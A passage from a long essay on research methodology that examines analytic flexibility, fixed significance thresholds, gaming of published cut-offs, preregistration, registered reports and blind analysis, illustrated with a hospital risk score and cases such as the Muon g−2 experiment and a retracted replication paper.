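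Rubin argues that a plan which permits departures is no more useful for assessing Mayo's kind of severity than no plan at all. He does not claim that severity survives the departures. Suppose a researcher plans to use Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, but switches to Welch's test if the variances turn out to differ. In repeated studies, other unforeseen problems would call for other changes. Nobody can say how many different tests the procedure might include, so nobody can calculate its false positive rate. This problem affects a lot of research, since about three-quarters of preregistered studies in the five fields Rubin surveys departed from their plans.

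But he uses the formula for k independent tests, which applies to a researcher who would report an effect if any of them passed. A researcher who switches to Welch's test relies on only one test for each sample. If each test has a 5 per cent false positive rate on the samples where the researcher uses it, the overall rate is also 5 per cent, however many tests the plan allows. The rate rises if the researcher tends to choose whichever test gives the better result, and with two tests it can reach at most 10 per cent.

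The reason for a change therefore matters more than the number of possible changes. In an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox, which Rubin discusses, a researcher who replaces x and y with their logarithms because this makes the relationship closer to a straight line need not correct for the choice, but one who does so because it gives a more significant result must. Rubin objects that the logarithms may do both, and then a statistician would have to know the researcher's private intentions to tell whether a correction is needed. A plan can avoid this problem by stating in advance what will trigger a change.

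Rubin is right that the false positive rate is unknown for changes that nobody foresaw. Hitzig and Stegenga argue that readers may still be able to put some bound on how much searching took place if they can compare the original plan with the final paper.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the hospital finds a file of blood results from 1998 that nobody has opened, and an analyst fixes a cut-off before reading it. The contents of the file could not have influenced the cut-off, so the analyst could not have overfitted them or used them to set a parameter, and the false positive rate is the stated 5 per cent. On a strictly temporal view, the file cannot contain a successful prediction because the data are older than the hypothesis, but none of the positions above implies this. The practical difficulty is showing that nobody had opened the file, including anyone whose earlier work suggested the cut-off.

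An analyst might derive a cut-off from physiology but publish it only after the results are known. For Worrall, what matters is whether the derivation needed the data, not whether the analyst had seen them. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit counts as evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers already knew about it, because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Mayo's criterion is harder to apply here. If physiology supports only one cut-off, the analyst would have used it whatever the data showed, and the test is sound. If physiology could have justified several, the choice is one of Gelman and Loken's forking paths.

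A search can also be harmless. Suppose the analysts try sixty encodings and get a significant result from all of them. If there is no effect, the probability of this is at most 5 per cent, the probability that any particular encoding gives a significant result. A claim based on unanimous agreement therefore passes a severe test, provided the analysts did not drop any encodings that disagreed. Worrall could also count the result as support for the general claim, since it does not depend on how they set the parameters. The analysts would still exaggerate the effect if they reported only the largest of the sixty estimates.

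The positions do conflict over a lucky guess. Suppose an analyst picks marker X from the twenty by drawing lots, tests only X and gets a significant result. For Mayo, this is an ordinary test with a 5 per cent false positive rate. Keynes says the lucky timing adds nothing. In the Bayesian calculation, the chance that X is useful rises from 1 to 14 per cent. That is slightly below the searcher's 16 per cent, because the searcher also learned that the other nineteen markers had failed. The two procedures therefore give almost the same reason to believe in X, even though the false positive rate is 5 per cent for the single test and 64 per cent for the search.

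The false positive rates are a good reason for a hospital to prefer the first procedure, or to correct the results of the second. But once a significant result is in, a doctor deciding whether to rely on X needs the 14 or 16 per cent figure.

In practice, a lucky guess may be hard to tell from knowledge. Patrick Maher imagines someone who correctly calls 99 coin flips in advance. Someone guessing would manage this only once in 2⁹⁹ attempts, so the caller almost certainly has a reliable method. An analyst who names the best of eighty cut-offs in advance gives much weaker evidence of having a reliable method, and may also have already looked at the data.

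### Readers who cannot see the search

Suppose a paper reports the result for marker X without explaining how the researchers chose that marker. A reader who assumes they planned the test for the same reason as the planner will give X an 80 per cent chance of being useful, while a reader who knows about the search will give it 16 per cent.

The two sides disagree less about this situation. Hitchcock and Sober say that timing matters when readers cannot inspect the method. On Keynes's argument, an early choice is worth knowing about because it often indicates that the researchers had a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Collins, whose 1994 paper is called "Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction", accepts that learning a theory predicted its data can give an additional reason to believe it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a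 scientist who fits a theory to the data and then pretends to have predicted them. It seems natural to say that she is claiming more support than she has, which makes sense only if fitting the data provides less support than predicting them.

Rubin accepts that a precise plan that allows no departures helps readers assess severity in Mayo's sense. But he would rely mainly on public criticism of the published claim, and he warns that readers may credit a theory for a prediction that was only a guess.

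Choosing a cut-off early can also make readers suspect the data. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated if the researcher fitted the hypothesis to them. A researcher who has publicly committed to a cut-off can no longer change it to suit the results, and so may be more tempted to alter the data. Readers who cannot see how the cut-off was chosen usually cannot see how the raw data were handled either, and a dated plan reassures them only about the cut-off.

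## What fixed thresholds prevent and what they invite

Suppose the hospital's board decides, before the analysts open the 500 old records, to adopt the risk score only if it catches at least 70 per cent of the deaths. The first version catches 60 per cent, so the board turns it down. If the board had waited to see the result before setting a threshold, somebody could have argued that 60 per cent is good for a score based on two blood tests, and nobody could have proved otherwise.

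Fixing the threshold stops the board from tuning it and lets everyone know beforehand what each result will lead to. A hit rate of 60 per cent then counts as a failure, which was impossible before anyone had defined success.

### Rules and discretion

This works only if the board keeps to its threshold, but it may have good reasons not to by the time the result arrives. Economists know this problem from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which found that a government that chooses the best policy on each occasion can get a worse outcome than one that follows fixed rules, even if it has the right aims and forecasts correctly.

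One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then has to build the levees. If the government could bind itself in advance never to protect the plain, people wouldn't build there, and it would need neither the levees nor a ban on building.

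Their main example is inflation. Suppose society's loss is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government then does best by choosing 2 per cent inflation, whatever people expect, because above that the harm from more inflation outweighs the benefit of lower unemployment. But people learn to expect 2 per cent, so it no longer surprises them, and unemployment is the same as it would have been with stable prices.

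The hospital could have the same problem with a company that sells it a risk score. Suppose the company delivers a score with a hit rate of 66 per cent, short of the required 70, after the hospital has trained its staff to use it. Starting again would cost more than the extra 4 points are worth, so a sensible board accepts the score. A company that expects this has little reason to pay for the work needed to reach 70.

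Kydland and Prescott stress that their argument concerns a game against people who anticipate policy, not a game against nature. Tuning a score on old blood samples still does harm, even though the samples can't change in anticipation of a policy. The board therefore has two reasons to fix its threshold, and either may apply without the other.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the two economists' award points out that binding rules also leave less room to respond to unexpected events. Later reformers mostly preferred to hand monetary policy to independent central bankers, with a price-stability objective set in advance. Similarly, the hospital could let an outside panel decide whether an unexpected event justifies an exception, since the panel would not have to pay for retraining the staff.

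### Where the number comes from

Many thresholds are conventions. Particle physicists, for example, usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations (5σ). At that threshold, the probability that background alone would produce so large an effect is about 3 in 10 million (Lyons, 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*).

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the 5σ rule to the search for new particles, which showed up as bumps in histograms. Physicists inspected so many histograms that some large bumps were bound to appear by chance. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an estimate that the field should expect several 4σ fluctuations and hundreds of 3σ ones every year. If physicists looked in 100,000 independent places a year, chance would produce about three bumps of at least 4σ each year,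 but one of at least 5σ only about every 35 years. The 5σ rule is thus a rough correction for the number of places physicists look, which nobody can count.

The 5σ threshold also allows for errors in the measurement itself. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) notes that an apparent 4σ effect is really a 2σ effect if the physicists have underestimated their main source of uncertainty by half. These risks vary between experiments, so the same paper calls it unreasonable to require 5σ of all of them. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) adds that more surprising claims should need stronger evidence. Most particle physicists expected the Higgs boson before anyone detected it, whereas a fifth force would surprise them.

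A hospital can instead calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. Say that flagging a patient who would otherwise die brings a benefit B, and flagging anyone else wastes C. Flagging a patient with risk r is worthwhile if rB exceeds (1 − r)C, or equivalently if r exceeds C/(B + C). If B is nine times C, the hospital should flag everyone with a risk above 10 per cent. The formula leaves only B and C to choose, but whoever estimates them could adjust them to get a preferred threshold.

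Theory sometimes supplies a threshold, as when a road authority warns of ice at 0 °C because water freezes there. When it doesn't, researchers can search for a cut-off in pilot data and then test it on different patients. Testing on different patients keeps the search from inflating the result, but the cut-off may be a poor one if the pilot study was small.

### The dispute over 0.05

According to *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), Ronald Fisher knew that 0.05 was an arbitrary choice when he introduced it. The 72 researchers want to lower the threshold to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between the two levels "suggestive". Under their assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4. They suggest that psychologists test about ten false hypotheses for every true one. At those odds, a result with p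 = 0.05 still leaves the null hypothesis about three times as likely as the effect. A p-value of 0.005 gives a Bayes factor of 14 to 26, which makes the effect more likely than not.

They also calculate how many significant findings are false. If 100 of 1,100 hypotheses are true, testing at 0.05 passes about 50 of the 1,000 false ones. Even if the tests detect every true one, a third of the 150 significant findings are false. At 0.005, only 5 of 105 are false, but researchers need about 70 per cent more participants to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

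In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) reply that no single significance level suits all research. They doubt that anyone can estimate the ratio of true to false hypotheses, or even say which hypotheses to count. Larger studies would leave less money for replications and encourage researchers to rely on easily recruited participants, such as students. They propose that researchers choose a level for each study by weighing the consequences of errors, and justify it before collecting data.

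A significance level has to be fixed before anyone sees the p-value, because a level chosen case by case is another parameter to tune. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, warn that lowering the standard level could lead researchers to choose it afterward, since some journals may adopt 0.005 while others keep 0.05. In the betting account of e-values, a test at 0.05 is like a $1 ticket that pays $20 if the p-value is below 0.05, and a test at 0.005 is like a $1 ticket that pays $200 if it is below 0.005. Under the null hypothesis, each returns $1 on average. Someone who sees the p-value and then picks the better ticket gets $200 with probability 0.005 and $20 with probability 0.045, for an average of $1.90.

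Others want no threshold at all. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) argues for this, and a 2019 commentary with 854 signatories called for researchers to stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. As Ioannidis (2019) explains in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, the signatories would keep p-values but discuss the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. They object that researchers dismiss important effects that miss the threshold, or treat missing it as proof of no effect. Opposite conclusions from p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are hard to defend.

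Ioannidis answers that science needs a filter to separate signal from noise. Mayo (2019) agrees, and quotes a warning by Hardwicke and Ioannidis that abandoning thresholds "may give bias a free pass". If no p-value counts against a claim, a researcher can present any result as support. Mayo accepts that the level should depend on the context and that researchers should report the actual p-value. Although both defend thresholds, Ioannidis signed the proposal for 0.005 and Mayo signed a rival proposal for case-by-case levels.

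*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the decade's debate, finds agreement on a narrower position. Researchers may use a justified threshold to make decisions, but they should not equate passing it with scientific importance, and they should report evidence on a continuous scale. A rule that the *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted in 2019 fits this position well. According to *(Excerpts from) ‘P-Value Thresholds’* (2019), the rule limits threshold-based claims to analyses whose plan included a method for controlling false positives.

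That seems the right condition, because a stricter significance level does not stop tuning. With twenty independent tests of useless markers, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the chance of at least one false positive from 64 to about 10 per cent. But running 205 tests at the stricter level raises the chance to 64 per cent again. Benjamin and colleagues agree that their proposal does not address such searches, which they say may well be the bigger problem.

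### Tuning moves upstream

The board's 70 per cent rule has the same weakness. The analysts cannot change the threshold, but they can leave out the transfers and try other weights until the score reaches 76 per cent. A fixed threshold may even encourage this, because a small improvement to a score just below it changes the verdict.

Psychologists have a similar threshold for questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to different items vary together, and a common rule of thumb requires at least .70. If k items have equal variances and an average correlation of r between pairs, alpha is

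kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

In a six-item questionnaire on anxiety, five items might correlate at 0.32 with one another, while the sixth correlates at only 0.10 with each of them. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.247, so alpha is .66. Dropping the sixth item raises alpha to .70.

The sixth item may have been a bad one. But a researcher who tries dropping each item and keeps the version with the highest alpha is selecting partly for luck, so alpha will probably be lower in the next sample. Without the sixth item, the questionnaire may also miss a part of anxiety that no other item covered. Adding items can also raise alpha. With an average correlation of just 0.1 between items, 21 items are enough for an alpha of .70. Panayides found in *Coefficient Alpha* that a test with enough items can have a high alpha even if it measures several different things.

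To see whether the rule of thumb affects what researchers report, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach’s Alpha Values at .70*, extracted alphas from three large collections:

| Source | Alpha values | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Psychological Association | over 30,000 | over 74,000 articles |
| Journals of industrial and organisational psychology | over 89,000 | over 14,000 articles |
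| PsycTests, a database of psychological measures | over 67,000 | over 60,000 measures |

Hussey and colleagues looked for unusual numbers of values at the customary thresholds of .70, .80 and .90. If researchers ignored the thresholds, the distribution should be smooth at each one. The team found a clear excess at .70, which it says legitimate measurement practices cannot explain.

Researchers may have tuned their questionnaires to reach .70, or journals may have rejected papers with lower values. The excess alone does not show how much each contributed. Either way, a reported alpha of exactly .70 is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if nobody had cared about that number.

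P-values show signs of similar pressure. In a study of the biomedical literature from 1990 to 2015, Ioannidis (2019) found that 96 per cent of the abstracts that used p-values included one of 0.05 or less. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only 80 per cent of single tests would be significant. Part of the gap may be harmless, because a study can run several tests and its abstract may mention only the main findings.

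Replication rates are more informative about results just below the threshold. Lakens and colleagues reanalysed a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the findings with original p-values between 0.005 and 0.05, 24 per cent replicated (11 of 45), compared with 49 per cent of those below 0.005 (23 of 47). They think tuning probably explains some of the difference. But findings with weaker evidence should replicate less often even without tuning, so these figures cannot show how common tuning is.

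### Cutting a scale in two

A threshold also discards information. A patient who scores 10.1 gets the same flag as one who scores 25, while a patient at 9.9 gets none.

If the score is normally distributed and the outcome rises linearly with it, replacing the score with "high" or "low" multiplies its correlation with the outcome by φ(z)/√[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of patients above the cut-off, z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. At the median, this factor is 0.80. The sample size needed to detect a weak correlation is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so a study that splits the score at the median needs about 57 per cent more patients. A study that compares the top fifth with the rest, as the hospital's flag does, needs about twice as many as one that uses the full score.

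Fixing the cut-off in advance does not reduce this loss. In Polley and Dignam's breast cancer example, a smooth curve showed a link with survival that a median split did not. The hospital can avoid most of the loss by keeping every patient's full score for research and using the threshold only to decide whom to flag.

### Gaming a published cut-off

A fixed threshold constrains the people doing the measuring, but once it is published, the people being measured know exactly how far they need to go. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other can then spend money or effort to change what the rule depends on.

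Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well, a book costs $10 and parents would pay up to $1,000 for a place. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, even a family with no books can buy enough to qualify, so everyone gets in.

The school can correct for this by publishing a cut-off of 200. A family with 100 books buys another 100 for $1,000. A family with 99 would have to spend $1,010, so it buys none. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but many families have bought books they will never read.

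Hardt and colleagues prove that such a shifted cut-off is the best rule for a broad class of cost functions, and give an efficient way to find it from data. In experiments on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But they also show that for more general cost functions, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding a rule that is only better than its close neighbours.

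### Committing to underuse the data

The shifted cut-off works perfectly because every family in the example is willing to pay the same amount. If some parents would pay $2,000, they could reach 200 books even if they started with none, and the number of books would partly measure wealth. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study such cases, where people differ in their ability to game a measure, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

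In a simple version of their model, each person has a true quality G and a gaming ability A. The measurer sees M = G + wA, where w is the weight that the decision gives to M, because people game more when the measure matters more. The measurer then gives each person an allocation of wM plus a constant and wants it to be as close as possible to G. If G and A are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best constant leaves an average squared error of

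(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term comes from giving too little weight to true quality and the second from gaming. The total error also splits into what gaming makes impossible to know and what the measurer loses by not making the best use of the data:

| Weight w | Lost to gaming | Lost by misusing the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the measure) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
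| 0.68 (best fit to gamed data) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (best fit before any gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A measurer who fits the rule to clean data chooses a weight of 1, which is no better than ignoring the measure once people respond. The best weight is 0.59. But in the data people produce under that rule, a weight of 0.74 would have predicted quality better. If the measurer refits the rule, people game it more, and further rounds of refitting lead to a weight of 0.68. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem, since each revision looks right for the current data but the result is worse than keeping the weight at 0.59.

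The gain from commitment is only about 9 per cent here. It can be far larger when the people with the lowest quality are the best at gaming, as may happen when unscrupulous sellers buy fake reviews for bad products. The conclusion can also reverse if the measurer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests.

Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, but their reasoning suggests a weakness of thresholds. An extra tenth of a point brings more nursing hours for a patient who scores 9.9 but not for one who scores 8. If nursing hours rose gradually with the score instead, wards would have less reason to push borderline patients over the threshold.

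### Restraining the measurer without informing the measured

The cut-off poses the same dilemma as the weights on the ward wall. Publishing it helps the wards game it, but if it stays secret, nobody outside can tell whether the board changed it after seeing the results.

The hospital could fix the threshold, leave it with a third party and reveal it only after the wards have submitted their data. This restrains both sides and suits a one-off trial, but it works less well for routine use. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. If scores run from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1, a ward that could submit any score it liked could find the cut-off in at most eight tries by halving the remaining range each time. Secrecy also prevents patients from checking decisions about their own care.

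The measurer can also disclose its rule partially. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the measurer commits to a rule and announces a list of candidates that includes the true one. The hospital might say that its cut-off is 9, 10 or 12. The most useful list to announce depends on what people already believe about the rule, and finding it can be computationally intractable.

Random audits let the hospital publish everything except which cases it will check. Suppose a false flag brings a ward four extra nursing hours, and auditors examine one flag in ten and catch every false one. If a caught ward loses the four hours plus a penalty, gaming is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 36 hours. But auditors need evidence the ward has not already influenced, which can be hard to get. A second blood test after the patient has had fluids won't show what the first should have been,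 but the recorded times of the test and the drip might. Frankel and Kartik also cite work on random rewards and deliberately noisy tests, which reduce the gain from gaming without requiring anyone to prove it happened.

Using several measures can help if they are hard to game together. Ward staff can raise a lactate reading by drawing blood early, but they cannot change a patient's age. But extra measures give the analysts more to choose from, so the hospital also has to fix the rule for combining them. Suppose it tests a useless treatment on three independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level. If the analysts may claim success on any one of them, the false positive rate is 14 per cent. Requiring all three lowers it to about 1 in 8,000, but a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all three only about half the time.

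## Preregistration and blind analysis

Fixing the threshold doesn't stop analysts from tuning the rest of the hospital's score. To prevent that, the hospital has to fix every encoding choice that affects the hit rate, through either preregistration or blind analysis. In preregistration, the analysts file their choices with a registry, which dates them, before seeing the data. In blind analysis, they may look at the data while making their choices, but someone hides the result from them until they have finished.

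### Writing a plan that leaves nothing open

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients, according to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026). People later used the registries to keep track of trials whose results never appeared. Psychologists and economists have since started registering their studies too, and have added detailed analysis plans. The Open Science Framework, a public repository, had 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019, as Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues report in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020).

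Bakker and colleagues want a plan to be specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every phase of the research in detail, from the design to the final report. A precise plan allows only one interpretation of each step. An exhaustive plan also rules out any step it doesn't describe.

Suppose the hospital's analysts write: "We will test whether the risk score identifies patients who die, leaving out those with unreliable blood values." They could later decide that transfers count as unreliable, or that they don't. They could use each patient's first, highest or last blood sample. They could drop patients with a missing value or treat them as unflagged, and count deaths in hospital or deaths within thirty days. Even with the weights and the cut-off fixed, that gives them 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 hit rates to choose from. A better plan would look like this:

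| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Patients | Every adult admitted from 1 March to 31 August, first admission only. Exclude patients on dialysis. Include transfers. |
| Score | 2 × lactate + 3 × creatinine, from the first sample after arrival |
| Missing values | Treat the patient as not flagged |
| Flag | Score of 10 or more, without rounding |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within thirty days of admission |
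| Measure | Flagged deaths divided by all deaths |
| Verdict | Adopt the score at 70 per cent or more, otherwise reject it |
| Anything else | Use no other exclusions, weights or cut-offs for the verdict. Label all further analyses as unplanned. |

The last row makes the plan cover every possible case. The dates matter too, because the analysts have already seen how the 500 old patients fared and need new patients.

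Few real plans are this specific. Bakker and colleagues compared 53 preregistrations written in a format that gave little guidance with 53 in a format that asked 26 detailed questions. They scored each plan from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of choice. On outliers, for example, a plan got 2 points if another researcher could reproduce both how it defined them and how it treated them, and 3 if it also ruled out other methods. Plans in the detailed format scored higher, with a Cliff's delta of 0.49. Ignoring ties, a random plan in that format would outscore a random plan in the other about three times out of four. Some of the gap may come from differences between the researchers who used each format, since those who used the detailed one were competing for $1,000 prizes.

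Both formats left some choices open. When two coders independently read the same plan, they agreed on how many hypotheses it contained only 14 per cent of the time.

### Registered reports

Even if the plan is perfect, a journal can reject a study for its disappointing result, so researchers still have a reason to want a good result. A registered report removes that reason. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers carry it out properly.

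A registered report takes more organisation than preregistration. Hofman and colleagues point out that it needs a team of qualified reviewers at an early stage, while preregistration needs only a third party willing to date a document.

### Hiding the result

An analysis is hard to plan in advance when nobody knows how the equipment will behave. Physicists often have to study their data before they can correct for a drifting detector. If they can see the result as they make these corrections, they may stop looking for errors once it agrees with what they expected.

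One solution is to hide the part of the data where a signal would appear. In a search for a rare particle decay, physicists can hide all events with energies near the expected value and estimate the background from events on either side. They fix their selection rules, then reveal the hidden events and count those that pass. Otherwise, someone who had seen four candidate events could find a plausible reason for a rule that removed one.

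Another solution is to add a secret offset to the result. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, did this to measure the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, a small correction to the strength of the particle's magnetism. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value between two and three parts per million above the theoretical prediction, and physicists wanted to know whether the gap was real. The new experiment went as follows:

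1. Muons circled in a magnetic ring while the direction of their spin rotated relative to their motion, about 229,000 times a second. The physicists found this frequency by timing the particles that decaying muons gave off, so the answer depended on the clock.
2. Two people outside the collaboration set the clock slightly away from its nominal 40 megahertz and kept the true setting secret. The possible settings covered a range of about 50 parts per million, so nobody analysing the data could tell whether a result favoured the theory or the Brookhaven value.
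3. Several teams analysed the data separately. Each added its own secret offset in software, which stopped the teams from steering towards one another's answers.
4. The teams removed the software offsets and checked that their results agreed, with the clock setting still hidden.
5. In February 2021 the collaboration agreed to reveal the clock setting and put it into the calculation. The result was close to Brookhaven's, and the collaboration published it that April.

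Theorists have since revised their prediction, which has largely removed the gap. The blinding protected only the measurement.

An offset works when analysts are tempted to match an expected value. It would not help the hospital, whose analysts want the highest hit rate they can get. If a colleague secretly subtracted 12 points from every hit rate, the same encoding would still rank first.

The colleague could instead shuffle the outcomes, assigning the 50 deaths at random among the 500 patients. The analysts could then find missing values and strange lactate readings and decide how to handle them. But any encoding that flags 100 patients would catch an average of 10 shuffled deaths, so the analysts could not tell which choices made the real score look good. Hofman and colleagues shuffled outcomes before giving a data set to researchers who had not yet written their plans. Analysts can't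 use shuffled data to fit the weights, because shuffling destroys the relationship the weights are supposed to capture.

### Why a decision-maker might demand a plan

In standard decision theory, a rational researcher whose aims stay the same has no reason to commit to an analysis in advance, because she gains nothing by misleading herself. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, argue that such plans become useful when an analyst chooses what to report and her aims differ from the decision-maker's.

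In their simplest example, a company has tried its risk score at three hospitals, and each trial either succeeded or failed. Let θ be the score's chance of success at any hospital, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The company wants to make the sale whatever θ is, but the board wants to buy only if θ is high enough. Reporting each trial costs the company 0.4 times the value of the sale, so it will report at most two. After s successes in n trials, the expected value of θ is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

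Suppose the board will buy only if the expected θ is at least 0.72. Three successes out of three would give an expected θ of 0.80, and two out of three only 0.60. But the company will report two successes whenever it has two or more, so the board can't tell these cases apart. θ averages 0.70 across them, and the board never buys. If the company has to name two trials beforehand, success in both gives an expected θ of 0.75, and the board can buy.

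If the board only needs θ to be at least 0.55, two successes out of three are enough to justify buying, and the company can be allowed to choose which two results to report. Requiring a plan would slightly lower the board's expected gain, from 0.075 to 0.067, because one of the successes might fall outside the named pair. The gain here is θ minus 0.55 when the board buys and zero when it doesn't.

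Kasy and Spiess find that pre-analysis plans help when the analyst has many results to choose from and reporting them is difficult, or when the decision-maker does not know how many results there are. If the analyst knows better than the decision-maker which tests are informative, the analyst should write the plan.

The analyst in this model selects results knowingly, unlike the researchers in Gelman and Loken's forking paths, who may therefore want a plan for their own sake.

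### Trials and papers with and without plans

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry in which researchers must declare a trial's main outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only 2 (8 per cent) found a significant benefit.

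Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, between 48 and 56 per cent of the trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact figure depends on how many of the twelve also showed a benefit on their registered main outcome.

But other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin find that the share of trials using a placebo stayed about the same, but they note that routine heart care had improved, so new treatments could add less benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing trials. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials, but only 4 of the 25 later ones, had a main outcome such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. This change in outcomes does not explain the fall, because among trials that counted deaths or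 clinical events, the number finding a benefit still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

A bigger problem is that 12 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law. Registration could still have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes after seeing the results, but it cannot have shaped the original designs. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and comparing two periods cannot show how much of the fall was due to registration.

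Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found a similar contrast between registered reports and ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44 per cent of 71 registered reports and 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers. They think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for claims they doubt, which would lower the success rate even if nobody had tuned their analysis.

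Preregistration without a journal's commitment seems to do less. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69 per cent of results were positive, compared with 68 per cent in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which should help them detect real effects, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

Preregistration may reduce p-hacking, which means tuning an analysis until the p-value is significant, only when it includes a detailed analysis plan. In the working paper *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The statistics from registered and unregistered studies had much the same distribution, but registered studies with a complete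 analysis plan showed significantly less sign of p-hacking. In the published version, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) add that registrations often have no analysis plan, or too little detail to constrain the analysis. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether good research practices make psychology findings easier to replicate. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods. Their replications succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues wrote that they had preregistered all their analyses, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole.

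Collins (2024) recounts in *The preregistration halo* that Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the plan and found no mention of comparing replicability with rigorous practices. They also found no definition of replicability, although the plan described other calculations at length. The definition can greatly affect the result. When another large project judged its replications of social-science findings by thirteen methods, the success rates ranged from 29 to 75 per cent.

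Jessica Hullman (2024) writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after the critique prompted an investigation that lasted more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites the lack of preregistration for the headline claim and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

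The weak point was the overall comparison, which the plan did not cover. This doesn't show that the 16 findings are false or that rigorous practices don't work. A plan gives little protection unless someone checks the paper against it, and Collins notes that the journal's reviewers seem not to have done so.

### Plans written after peeking

A dated plan is of little use if whoever wrote it had already seen the results. Collins cites a study that found only half of the trials in the American Economic Association's registry were registered before the intervention began.

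Researchers can make a plan harder to alter by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits even one character. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, has hashes for its plan and analysis scripts, and the analysis stops if a script differs from the frozen version. But only a private repository records when the researchers froze the plan, so readers can use the hash to check that a copy is genuine, but not that the plan came before the results. A date from an outside registry would be better evidence of when the plan was frozen.

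Researchers can also disclose what they have already seen. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs from before the freeze and ten added after it, so readers can weigh the two groups differently.

When researchers use language models to label texts, even a registration date recorded by an outside party is weak evidence, because they can try every available model before registering and leave no trace. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompts, the analysis and a rule for which models are eligible. Researchers then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompts to that model before registering.

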